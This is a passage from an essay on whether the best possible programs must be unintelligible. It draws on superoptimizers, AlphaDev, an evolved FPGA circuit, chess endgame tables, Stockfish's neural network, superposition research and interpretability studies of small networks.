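These results count against the idea that a capable system must rely on concepts people lack. The intermediate steps were ordinary words, and changing them changed the conclusions in ways a person could predict. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so the method does not depend on access to Claude.

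But the method looks only for patterns that correspond to single tokens in the vocabulary, so it would miss a concept for which people have no word. Gurnee and colleagues also found lists of tokens they could not interpret, and did not know whether these were noise or meaningful content they had failed to recognise. Even the lists that make sense do not show how the concepts relate to each other. For example, a list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify that the spider has eight legs.

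The word patterns are also only a small part of what is inside the model. About 25 were typically active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. But when the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into its word patterns and everything else, the word patterns had more effect on the model's answers. They made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, yet swapping them brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when everything else was swapped.

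Much of the model's skill bypasses the word patterns. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest word patterns reduced the model's accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step almost to zero, but hardly affected its ability to judge sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the word patterns mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. Those are not necessarily alien concepts, but the method does not explain how the model uses them.

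### Familiar structure with unreadable detail

A defender of Wyeth could accept all of this and reply that recognisable concepts do not make a program intelligible. Suppose a delivery company's computer stores the shortest route through 1,000 addresses. Everyone understands addresses, roads and distances, and anyone can follow the route on a map. But there may be no reason why one address comes 412th except that all of the more than $10^{2500}$ other possible orders are longer, which makes the route unintelligible in one sense.

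The best program for a machine could contain millions of small adjustments that have no short explanation. Its highest-level divisions might still match the ones people make, because the environment rewards them, while the adjustments might provide the last few per cent of its performance. A program without them would be easier to understand but would score lower.

This reply defends a weaker claim than the one Wyeth made. He wrote that the best agent's cognitive structures would be "completely unintelligible", but an engineer who can identify the delivery program's map, its list of addresses and its stored route understands a good deal about it. She could check that the route visits every address, predict which streets the van will use, and see what would have to change if a bridge closed. She just couldn't explain why this order is the shortest.

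## What do the best known programs for small machines look like?

For a few very small tasks, we know the best program because a computer has tried every shorter one. These programs are strange to read, but people have usually managed to explain them. Such searches are impractical for larger tasks, so the evidence there comes from strong programs that may not be the best. Chess is especially useful because engineers have written readable and unreadable programs for the same machines and played them against each other.

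### Searching for the shortest program

A compiler translates a programmer's code into the instructions of a particular processor. It follows general rules, so the result is often longer than it needs to be. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest version. It takes a short routine and tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gives the same outputs as the original.

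His main example was the sign function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A compiler turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers would need eight, using comparisons and jumps, and clever ones could manage six. The search found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

The four instructions use two storage slots, d0 and d1, and the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction had to carry or borrow. The input starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1:

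| Instruction | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d0 to itself | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Doubling a number moves its leftmost bit, which marks negative numbers, into the carry flag. The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry flag from d1, which leaves −1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before. Subtracting anything except zero from zero requires a borrow, so the third instruction sets the carry flag for every input except zero. The last instruction combines d1 with the carry flag.

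Massalin's program checked candidates by running them on a few test inputs. It rejected only programs that gave a wrong answer, so it could not miss a shorter correct program built from the instructions it was allowed to use. It could, however, accept a program that fails on some untested input. For the sign function, the tests covered the whole numbers from −1,024 to 1,024, but not −2,147,483,648, the lowest number a 32-bit slot can hold, which becomes zero when doubled. The routine still works there, because the carry left by the second instruction forces the third one to borrow.

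Massalin inspected the winning programs by hand and found no incorrect ones. Cox (2008) agrees in *Superoptimizer* that a person can check such results analytically. An earlier version of Massalin's program compared the full logic of each candidate with that of the original, but it could test only about 40 programs per second, while the quicker method could test 50,000.

Other results looked just as odd at first and were just as easy to explain. Some machines store decimal numbers with four bits per digit, so 47 appears in memory as 4 × 16 + 7, or 71. To convert it to an ordinary binary number, a program has to subtract 6 for every ten. The search found a six-step routine that isolates the tens digit, stored as 64, divides it by 8 to get 8, and subtracts the result three times, which gives 71 − 24 = 47. Massalin also built a routine for eight-digit numbers by searching for three parts separately.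 Its first part used the same six steps to convert four pairs of digits at once.

He noticed that certain combinations of instructions kept recurring. For example, the first two instructions of the sign routine also appeared in a routine for absolute values. The optimal programs relied on ideas that most programmers didn't know, but programmers learned them and could reuse the combinations. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, applied the same kind of search to a widely used compiler.

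The best program also depends on the processor. On Intel's 8086, the sign function needs only three instructions. Massalin's absolute-value routine is longer than the usual one, but it avoids jumps, so Massalin thought it might run faster on processors that handle jumps slowly.

The search time grows exponentially with program length. Finding a 12-instruction program took several hours. If that search took five hours and each extra instruction multiplied the time by six, finding a 30-instruction program would take about 58 billion years. Massalin therefore found the method most useful for small pieces of a larger program whose overall logic a person had designed, and used it this way to write a 500-byte version of a standard printing function.

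### Searches that cannot try everything

AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for short programs without testing them all. It builds a program one instruction at a time and learns from experience which additions tend to lead to correct and efficient programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it on routines that sort a handful of numbers and that larger sorting programs call constantly. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the results as improvements on algorithms that engineers had refined for decades.

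| Task | Instructions in the human version | Instructions in AlphaDev's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

It is easy to explain how AlphaDev saved an instruction when sorting three numbers, A, B and C. By this point the routine has put B and C in order, so B is no larger than C. The human version then compared all three numbers to find the smallest. But the smallest must be the smaller of A and B, so the routine can leave out an instruction that copies a number. If A is 5, B is 2 and C is 9, the smaller of 5 and 2 is the smallest of all three.

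The larger savings came from arranging the work differently. To sort up to four numbers, AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, inserts it where it belongs, as people often do when sorting a hand of cards.

Mankowitz and colleagues proved by exhaustive search that no correct program of the same kind can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. The search took more than three days, even with shortcuts, and they considered the same proof infeasible for four numbers. The longer routines in the table are therefore only the best anyone had found.

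In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Nobody has proved that 48 is the minimum. Anyone can verify the new method by expanding the formulas, but that does not explain why 48 multiplications are enough. Within about a month, mathematicians had found a version that does not need complex numbers.

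AlphaEvolve also produced a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google reported that the rule recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Its engineers preferred it to a rule from a neural network partly because they could read and debug it, and they said it also performed better. No one has shown that the rule is optimal.

### A circuit that nobody designed

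Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady low voltage for one and a steady high voltage for the other. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip whose 4,096 cells can be rewired by software. Each cell normally performs a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours.

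The task would have been easy with a clock to time the signals, but Thompson did not provide one. A cell reacts within about 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the cells could not measure such a long interval on their own.

Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a wiring. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it the tones for five seconds, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. The computer then made the next 50 strings by exchanging parts among the best ones and changing a few random bits. After about 4,100 rounds, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

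To find out which cells the circuit needed, a program held cells at constant values, one at a time, and left them that way if the circuit still performed as well. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Several of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

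Later work explained much of this. The unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and slightly altered the delays. While the input was high, the whole circuit settled within 20 billionths of a second and then did nothing, yet when the input dropped, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Researchers worked out how two of the circuit's three parts turned a small difference in the third into a steady answer, but not what caused the difference. One guess was a slow build-up of charge somewhere on the chip. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components reproduced the behaviour.

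Thompson's search tested about 250,000 of roughly $10^{542}$ possible wirings, so it gave no reason to think that the winning circuit was optimal. The search also did not reward circuits for using fewer cells. Thompson claimed that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but admitted that some genius might prove him wrong.

The circuit was strange mainly because Thompson's search did not follow the rules human designers use. Designers divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and use a clock so that signals have time to settle. These rules make a design possible to analyse. Thompson's argument gives Wyeth some support, because the best circuit under the designers' rules cannot beat the best circuit overall. The experiment did not measure how far short it would fall, if at all.

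The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another circuit from the final population was almost perfect there. He proposed testing each wiring on about ten chips at different temperatures. A circuit that scored well on all of them could not depend on the quirks of a single chip, so it would lack one of the things that made the original hard to understand.

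### Perfect play from a table

Chess offers larger examples whose quality is not in doubt. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a program that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories (not the designer of the circuit) presented in 1977. It played the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Nobody had a complete set of rules for this ending, so Thompson had the computer work out what to do in each of its four million positions.

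A computer builds such a table by working backwards. It first marks every checkmate position. Then it marks the positions from which the stronger side can reach checkmate in one move, followed by those in which every move by the weaker side leads to a marked position. It repeats these steps until it finds no new positions. The finished table gives the quickest win and the longest resistance, and the way it is built proves that both are correct.

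Chess masters knew that the queen should beat the rook, and standard advice was for the weaker side to keep the rook close to the king, but the table often separated them. Michie, quoted in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), wrote that this defence seemed "so bizarre and counter-intuitive" that the masters were at a loss. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes strong players at a tournament who called the win easy and then repeatedly failed to achieve it.

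One of them, the grandmaster Walter Browne, came to understand the ending well enough to win it, though not as efficiently as the table. He bet Thompson that he could beat the table from a position that the queen can win in 31 moves. He failed to do it within the 50 moves that the rules allow, studied the ending, and then won a second attempt on the fiftieth move.

Other tables can't be understood even in that way. *can we solve chess one day* (2010) discusses a position in which White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but only by starting with a quiet king move that neither of the post's two writers could explain. In one ending with six pieces, the win takes 243 moves. A person can check any single move by following the table's answers to every reply, but the result is a huge list of variations with no general idea connecting them.

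A table is optimal only in the sense that its moves are proven correct. A smaller or faster program might choose the same moves. At one byte per position, the queen-and-rook table would fill half the memory of the 8-megabyte computer used in earlier examples, and other endings would have to fit in the rest. Each additional piece makes the tables about a hundred times larger. In the format most chess programs now use, the tables for up to five pieces take about a gigabyte, and those for seven take about 18 terabytes.

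### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning in Britain, wanted programs whose knowledge people could use. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), he treated making a program intelligible to its user as a separate aim from making its information more accurate or quicker to deliver. He argued that people can understand a program only if it has the right balance between what it stores and what it calculates. A program falls outside this "human window" if it stores a table too large for anyone to remember, or if it calculates almost everything afresh, in more steps than anyone can follow. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) attributes the window's limits to the brain's limits on storage and computation.

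In one simple game, the most understandable program is also the shortest and one of the fastest. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program could store the right move for each pile size in a table of 21 entries, search through all 223,317 ways the game can go, or use the rule that a player should always leave a multiple of four. With 1,000 matches, the table has 1,000 entries and there are more than $10^{264}$ possible games, but the rule is the same.

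Nobody has found such a rule for queen against rook. *High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (Michie, 1982) is about problems for which both a direct calculation and a complete table would be too large. Programmers mostly left these problems alone during the first twenty years of computing, because human experts could usually produce acceptable approximations for jobs such as scheduling transport.

According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a rule learned by a machine can make people's understanding worse if learning it means considering more possibilities than working memory can hold. The rule doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments with simple two-player games, in which people who received rules within these limits did better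 than people who learned unaided, and people who received rules outside the limits did worse.

Human limits on memory and calculation define Michie's window, but the best balance of storage and calculation for a program depends on the machine. A program need not stay within human limits if its processor can look up an entry in millions of stored values as easily as it adds two numbers. The best program will fall inside the window only if the task has a rule like the one for matches, or if the machine is too small for the alternatives.

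### Stockfish replaces its rules

For comparison, Stockfish is a free program that runs on ordinary hardware and has been one of the strongest chess players in the world for over a decade. It works as Shannon suggested, by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated the score with hand-written rules about things like the number of pieces, the safety of the king and how freely the pieces could move.

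These rules were readable, but the numbers in them were harder to understand. In Stockfish 11, a rook was worth 1,276 points in the middle of the game and 1,380 near the end. Developers found such values by adjusting them and playing many thousands of test games. It was easy to see why a rook became more valuable as the board emptied, but nobody could explain why it should be worth 1,276 points rather than 1,270.

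In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that computes the score instead. Its inputs record where each piece stands relative to the king, and its first layer has about 10.5 million weights. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program adds and subtracts the effects of those changes from the first layer's previous output rather than recomputing it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that larger networks need.

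The developers played the two versions against each other on the same hardware. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 per cent, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. In 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads for each side, the gain was 89 points. The network took longer to assess each position, so the program examined fewer of them, but its assessments were better, which more than made up for the lost speed.

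For a while Stockfish kept the old rules for positions where one side was far ahead, but version 16.1, released in 2024, removed them. With the old rules, a user could see how much of a score came from king safety and how much from pawns. The newer program can estimate how much a piece contributes by removing it and rescoring the position, but it cannot divide the score into familiar categories like these.

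This is good evidence that learned weights can beat readable rules on the same machine, even after years of work on the rules. It is weaker evidence about the best possible programs, because nobody has shown that either version was optimal, and people might have found better rules with more time. The developers also trained the network on scores that Stockfish had produced by searching ahead from millions of positions, so some of what the network learned was a quick way to predict the results of a longer calculation. The search is still ordinary code that programmers can read and modify.

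### How far the small cases generalise

The programs with the best proof of optimality are also the ones that people have explained most completely, but this may be only because they are short. A computer can prove that a program is the shortest only by ruling out all the alternatives, which is feasible for a dozen or so instructions. Short programs also tend to be easier to explain because they have fewer interactions to trace. A program with four instructions has six pairs that might affect each other, while one with 1,000 has almost half a million. Still, people can't always explain short programs, as the machines from the busy beaver search showed.

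In chess, as with the delivery company's route, a program can use extra memory to store details that have no short explanation. On a smaller machine, it may be better to store fewer details. In 1980 one researcher tried to fit the queen-and-rook table into a cheap chess computer by storing less and having the program look several moves ahead, but did not quite succeed. For endings with two knights against a bishop or a knight, another researcher studied the complete tables and extracted rules about where checkmates can occur. People can read these rules, and a program can use them to recognise possible wins with far less memory than the tables need.

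## Does limited capacity make neural networks hard to read?

Stockfish became both stronger and harder to read when a neural network replaced its hand-written rules. Wyeth treats this tradeoff as inevitable. In *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, he goes directly from his claim about the best program to concluding that mechanistic interpretability is doomed. He has a point about capacity, because a network that has to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons must use some neurons for more than one property. But researchers can work out when this happens, and some kinds of limit don't cause it.

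### Storing two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to understand almost completely. Their model squeezes a list of features (properties of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture) into a shorter list of numbers, then tries to recover the original list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features and $x'$ is the model's reconstruction of it. The weights $W$ compress the list, $W^T$ applies the same weights in reverse to expand it, and $b$ adds a constant to each output. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the training data, each feature is either absent (zero) or present with a random strength between 0 and 1.

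The smallest interesting case has two features and room for only one number. With the weights $W = [1, -1]$, the model stores the first feature minus the second. It decodes a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. If the first feature has a strength of 0.8 and the second is absent, the model stores 0.8 and recovers both features. If the second is also present, with a strength of 0.3, the model stores 0.5 and outputs 0.5 and 0, both wrong.

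The alternative is to give the number entirely to the first feature and always guess the average for the second. The table compares the average squared error of the two designs, assuming that both features matter equally:

| Chance that each feature is present | Error from ignoring the second feature | Error from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
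| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing a number works better whenever each feature is present less than about 57 per cent of the time. It causes errors only when both features are present, which seldom happens if they are rare. If each appears once in a hundred inputs, they appear together once in ten thousand. Sharing depends on the ReLU, which turns the unwanted negative reading into a harmless zero. Elhage and colleagues show that without it, a model never gains by representing more features than it has numbers.

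When a model has only two numbers in which to store five features, it represents each stored feature as a direction in a plane. When the features were always present, the trained model placed the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, which a negative constant $b$ can cancel.

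Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent two groups of ten features, whose members always appeared together, using only ten numbers. The model placed the features within each group at right angles, so they overlapped only with features from the other group. If large networks do the same, someone who studied only inputs about one subject might find very little overlap.

### How a neuron comes to respond to several features

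In these first models, the stored numbers did not meaningfully correspond to neurons, since rotating the map would not change the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues then applied a ReLU to the stored numbers as well, which made each one the output of a particular neuron.

In one such model, trained with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were present at least half the time. When they were present less than about 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. One active neuron could therefore represent any of four features, but the two active neurons together identify the feature.

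Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated features polysemantic. Such neurons can compute with features as well as store them. In another experiment, a network used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The ordinary method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. As the features became rarer, more of the neurons handled several features, and all of them did when each feature appeared in only one in a thousand inputs.

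Elhage and colleagues worked out how some of these neurons work. A neuron might take in one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, then pass its result to the first feature's output with a weight of ½ and to the second's with a weight of 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's result is 2. The first output is then correctly 1, but the second is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron prevents this error by subtracting a large amount from the second output whenever the first feature is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. The two neurons can be explained clearly as a pair, though neither makes much sense alone.

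Superposition also made the models more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to confuse them. An agent whose opponents look for such weaknesses might therefore score higher with less superposition.

### Computing with overlapping features

Much of the theory concerns a calculation called AND, which gives 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. A neuron can compute it by adding the two features, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. With 1,000 features, a network with one neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons.

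*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller design. Each neuron takes input from a random group of features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. To detect a particular pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons whose groups contain both features. All of these neurons are active if both features are present, but only a few are otherwise, because the other features in their groups are rarely present. A neuron with 20 features in its group responds to any of 190 pairs, so a list of the inputs that activate it would look jumbled.

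The number of neurons this requires grows more slowly than the number of features $m$. If the input features already overlap, then ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$ according to the paper's abstract but as $\sqrt{m}$ according to one of its theorems. The outputs are approximate, and only a few features can be present at once.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random weights can very probably compute every pairwise AND as a weighted sum of its neurons. The random weights are noise, but a short proof shows why they work. Only the weights in the final sum differ from one AND to another.

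Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found limits on how far such sharing can go. They considered networks that must compute $m'$ chosen ANDs (or rearrange $m'$ features in any chosen order) with inputs and outputs that both overlap. Up to constant factors, their results are:

| Resource | No network can use less than | Their design uses |
|---|---|---|
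| Neurons | $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ | $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ |
| Parameters | $m' \log m'$ | $m' \log^2 m'$ |

The lower limits come from counting. There are $1{,}000!$ ways to rearrange 1,000 features, and a network that can learn any of them needs a different setting of its weights for each. That takes at least 8,530 bits, or 1,067 weights at 8 bits each. A fully connected layer must be at least 33 neurons wide to have that many weights. Adler and Shavit used Kolmogorov complexity to show that a similar limit holds for networks that sometimes make mistakes.

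A network with $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features of this kind, although it can store exponentially many. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 neurons could compute up to about 7.5 million features, compared with 10,000 if each feature had its own neuron. If neurons are the scarce resource and each useful feature is rarely active, the best network will almost certainly use superposition. This supports Wyeth's expectation that individual neurons will be hard to read.

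The advantage shrinks quickly as more features appear at once. Adler and Shavit's design can handle $v$ of them, but the resources it needs grow with $v2^v$, which is 8 for two features and more than 10,000 for ten.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated more exactly how many numbers a single layer needs to store the overlapping features when it computes the AND of every pair, though they allowed each AND its own output unit. With a million features, ten present at a time, their approximate formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 numbers.

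The requirement is lower if the designer tunes the threshold at which each output switches on. It also depends on what counts as success. Keeping the average number of errors close to zero takes more room than getting every answer right in almost every case, because one unlucky overlap can make many answers wrong at once. Such failures are too rare to change the chance of a perfect result much, but they raise the average. The best amount of overlap therefore depends on both the hardware and how errors are scored.

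### Saving neurons is different from saving memory

Wyeth's fixed hardware has limited memory and speed, but an ordinary computer doesn't have a fixed number of neurons. Adler and Shavit's counting argument shows that superposition can't save much memory compared with a plain list. Suppose a program has to compute a million arbitrary ANDs from 100,000 features. There are about 5 billion possible pairs, so choosing one takes about 32 bits, and any program that can handle every such task needs at least 32 million bits.

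A list that names the two features in each pair uses 17 bits per name, or 34 million bits in total. This is only about 6 per cent above the minimum, so no tangled network could do the same job with much less memory. The list would fill half of the 8-megabyte computer's memory and, like the telephone directory, would be long but readable.

The list might be slower. Graphics processors are built to multiply large grids of numbers, which suits a narrow network with overlapping features, while following a list means jumping around in memory. The list might be faster on a different processor. So the case for superposition in the best program depends on details of the machine that Wyeth did not specify.

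Trained networks also don't necessarily reach these limits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network for the all-pairs problem that does not approach them, because its designer allowed it plenty of parameters and restricted only the number of neurons.

### When saving energy separates the features

A shortage of energy can make neural networks easier to read. Neurons in the brain often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the animal's position or its distance from an object. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) explain this by the fact that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and use energy when they fire.

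Suppose two independent quantities each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents one of them must add 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero. A neuron that represents 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second can go as low as −1.4, so it must add 1.4. If energy is proportional to the square of the activity, and each quantity is equally likely to have any value in its range, two mixed neurons use an average of 4.59 units, while two neurons that each represent one quantity carry the same information using 2.67.

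Whittington and colleagues proved that when the total variation in activity is fixed, each neuron in a representation that uses the least energy responds to at most one quantity. A second theorem covers networks that receive only mixtures of the quantities and have to reconstruct those mixtures. The published version left out some assumptions the theorem needs, such as a fixed total strength for the output weights, and the researchers have since corrected it.

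Their experiments agreed with the theory. Small networks learned to process six independent quantities in separate parts when training kept their activity non-negative and penalised both activity and large weights. Removing any one of these conditions produced neurons that mixed quantities. In deeper networks whose inputs were distorted versions of the quantities, the quantities stayed mixed in the early layers and separated in the later ones.

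This doesn't contradict the toy models, because Whittington and colleagues' second theorem assumes at least as many neurons as quantities. With that many neurons, limited energy favours representing each quantity in separate neurons, whereas a shortage of neurons favours sharing them. The quantities must also be independent. In a task where objects always appear in the same places, the theory predicts that neurons will mix an animal's location with its position relative to the objects. For an artificial agent, energy would affect which program is best only if the score penalised electricity use or the machine had a limited supply.

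### How completely researchers have explained small networks

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. They had trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two, but with 113 hours instead of 12.

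Nanda and colleagues found that the network treated numbers as positions on circles, much like the hours on a clock face. It combined the positions using the rule

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles for the two numbers. It then gave each possible answer a score that was highest when the answer's angle matched the sum. Several circles, on which the numbers went round at different rates, helped separate the right answer from its neighbours. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network, but people already understood it.

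Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks learned a different method for the same task. These networks found the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the angles. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between nine and five lies in the direction of seven, and doubling seven gives fourteen, or two o'clock. This method fails for opposite positions such as twelve and six, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, so the network relies on other circles for those. Small changes to the network's design determined which method it learned, and some networks used both. A complete explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

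These were favourable cases, because the task has a neat mathematical structure. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of harder networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC's researchers studied three networks in detail, each of which takes a short list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | Explanation |
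|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | partial |

By ARC's strict standard, an explanation should make it possible to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without testing it on examples, and shouldn't depend on too many coincidences. ARC counts each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way as one bit of surprise, and considers the explanation complete if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network needed about 40 bits, roughly half of them for two pairs of numbers that matched to within one part in 2,048. ARC thought training had plausibly supplied that much selection.

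The hand-built version of the smallest network is easy to understand. It subtracts the first number from the second. If the result is positive, the first number is the smaller, and so the second largest of the two. The hand-built network has the same ten parameters as the trained one. With exact arithmetic, it never makes a mistake, so no network of that size can be more accurate. At least one of the best possible networks for this tiny task is therefore completely intelligible.

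The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC could explain five of them. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Another records how much the most recent number raised the maximum. A third measures how far the most recent number falls below the largest so far. The other two make the same comparison, but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. This helps find the second largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

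The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of them to parts of its own design. It also had no way to track the errors from its approximations. People who took up the problem online have described more of the mechanism, including a spiral pattern in the neurons' activity that encodes position. ARC said it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random examples.

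ARC's readable network for this task was more accurate, but it used 22 neurons, or 726 parameters in the same layout. So the task has an intelligible solution, but this doesn't show that one fits in 432 parameters. Nobody has shown that the trained network is the best of its size either. The remaining 11 neurons might be a clever use of limited space or an untidy method that training happened to find.

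### The same picture from two kinds of network

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in 2025 that training itself causes much of the disorder. They compared networks that draw pictures by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the program made small random changes to the networks that drew them. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple without setting out to draw them.

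Kumar and colleagues then trained networks of the same layout to reproduce those pictures, using the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the weights to reduce the error. The new networks produced almost identical pictures but were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network for the skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. The left and right sides changed together where a person would expect them to. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

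They called the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network calculates related things separately, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They suggested that large models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at learning new things and at handling unfamiliar cases.

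The two networks had the same layout and drew the same picture, so limited capacity cannot explain why only one was tidy. But a few small picture-drawing networks can't show how much of the disorder in a language model has the same cause. People also helped produce the Picbreeder networks by recognising promising faces and keeping them, and nobody knows how to get the same benefit when training a large model.

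More ordinary training choices also affect superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that adjusting weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, is a good way to control how much superposition small networks use. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, penalising the neurons' activity removed superposition but increased the error.

### Reading large models in 2026

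If a large network stores overlapping features, researchers can try to separate them after training. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Elhage and colleagues compare this overlap, called superposition, to a small network imitating a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. With a complete list of the patterns, researchers could convert the small network into the large one.

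Adler and Shavit note that Anthropic's researchers had identified about 12 million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought their list was likely still "orders of magnitude short" of complete. In 2025 another Anthropic team traced the chains of features behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

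In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and they reduced their work on sparse autoencoders. They later argued for a pragmatic approach that judges methods by their usefulness on specific problems. Other researchers still aimed for complete explanations, and ARC released AlgZoo partly as a test for them. Language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so ARC considers understanding AlgZoo's networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

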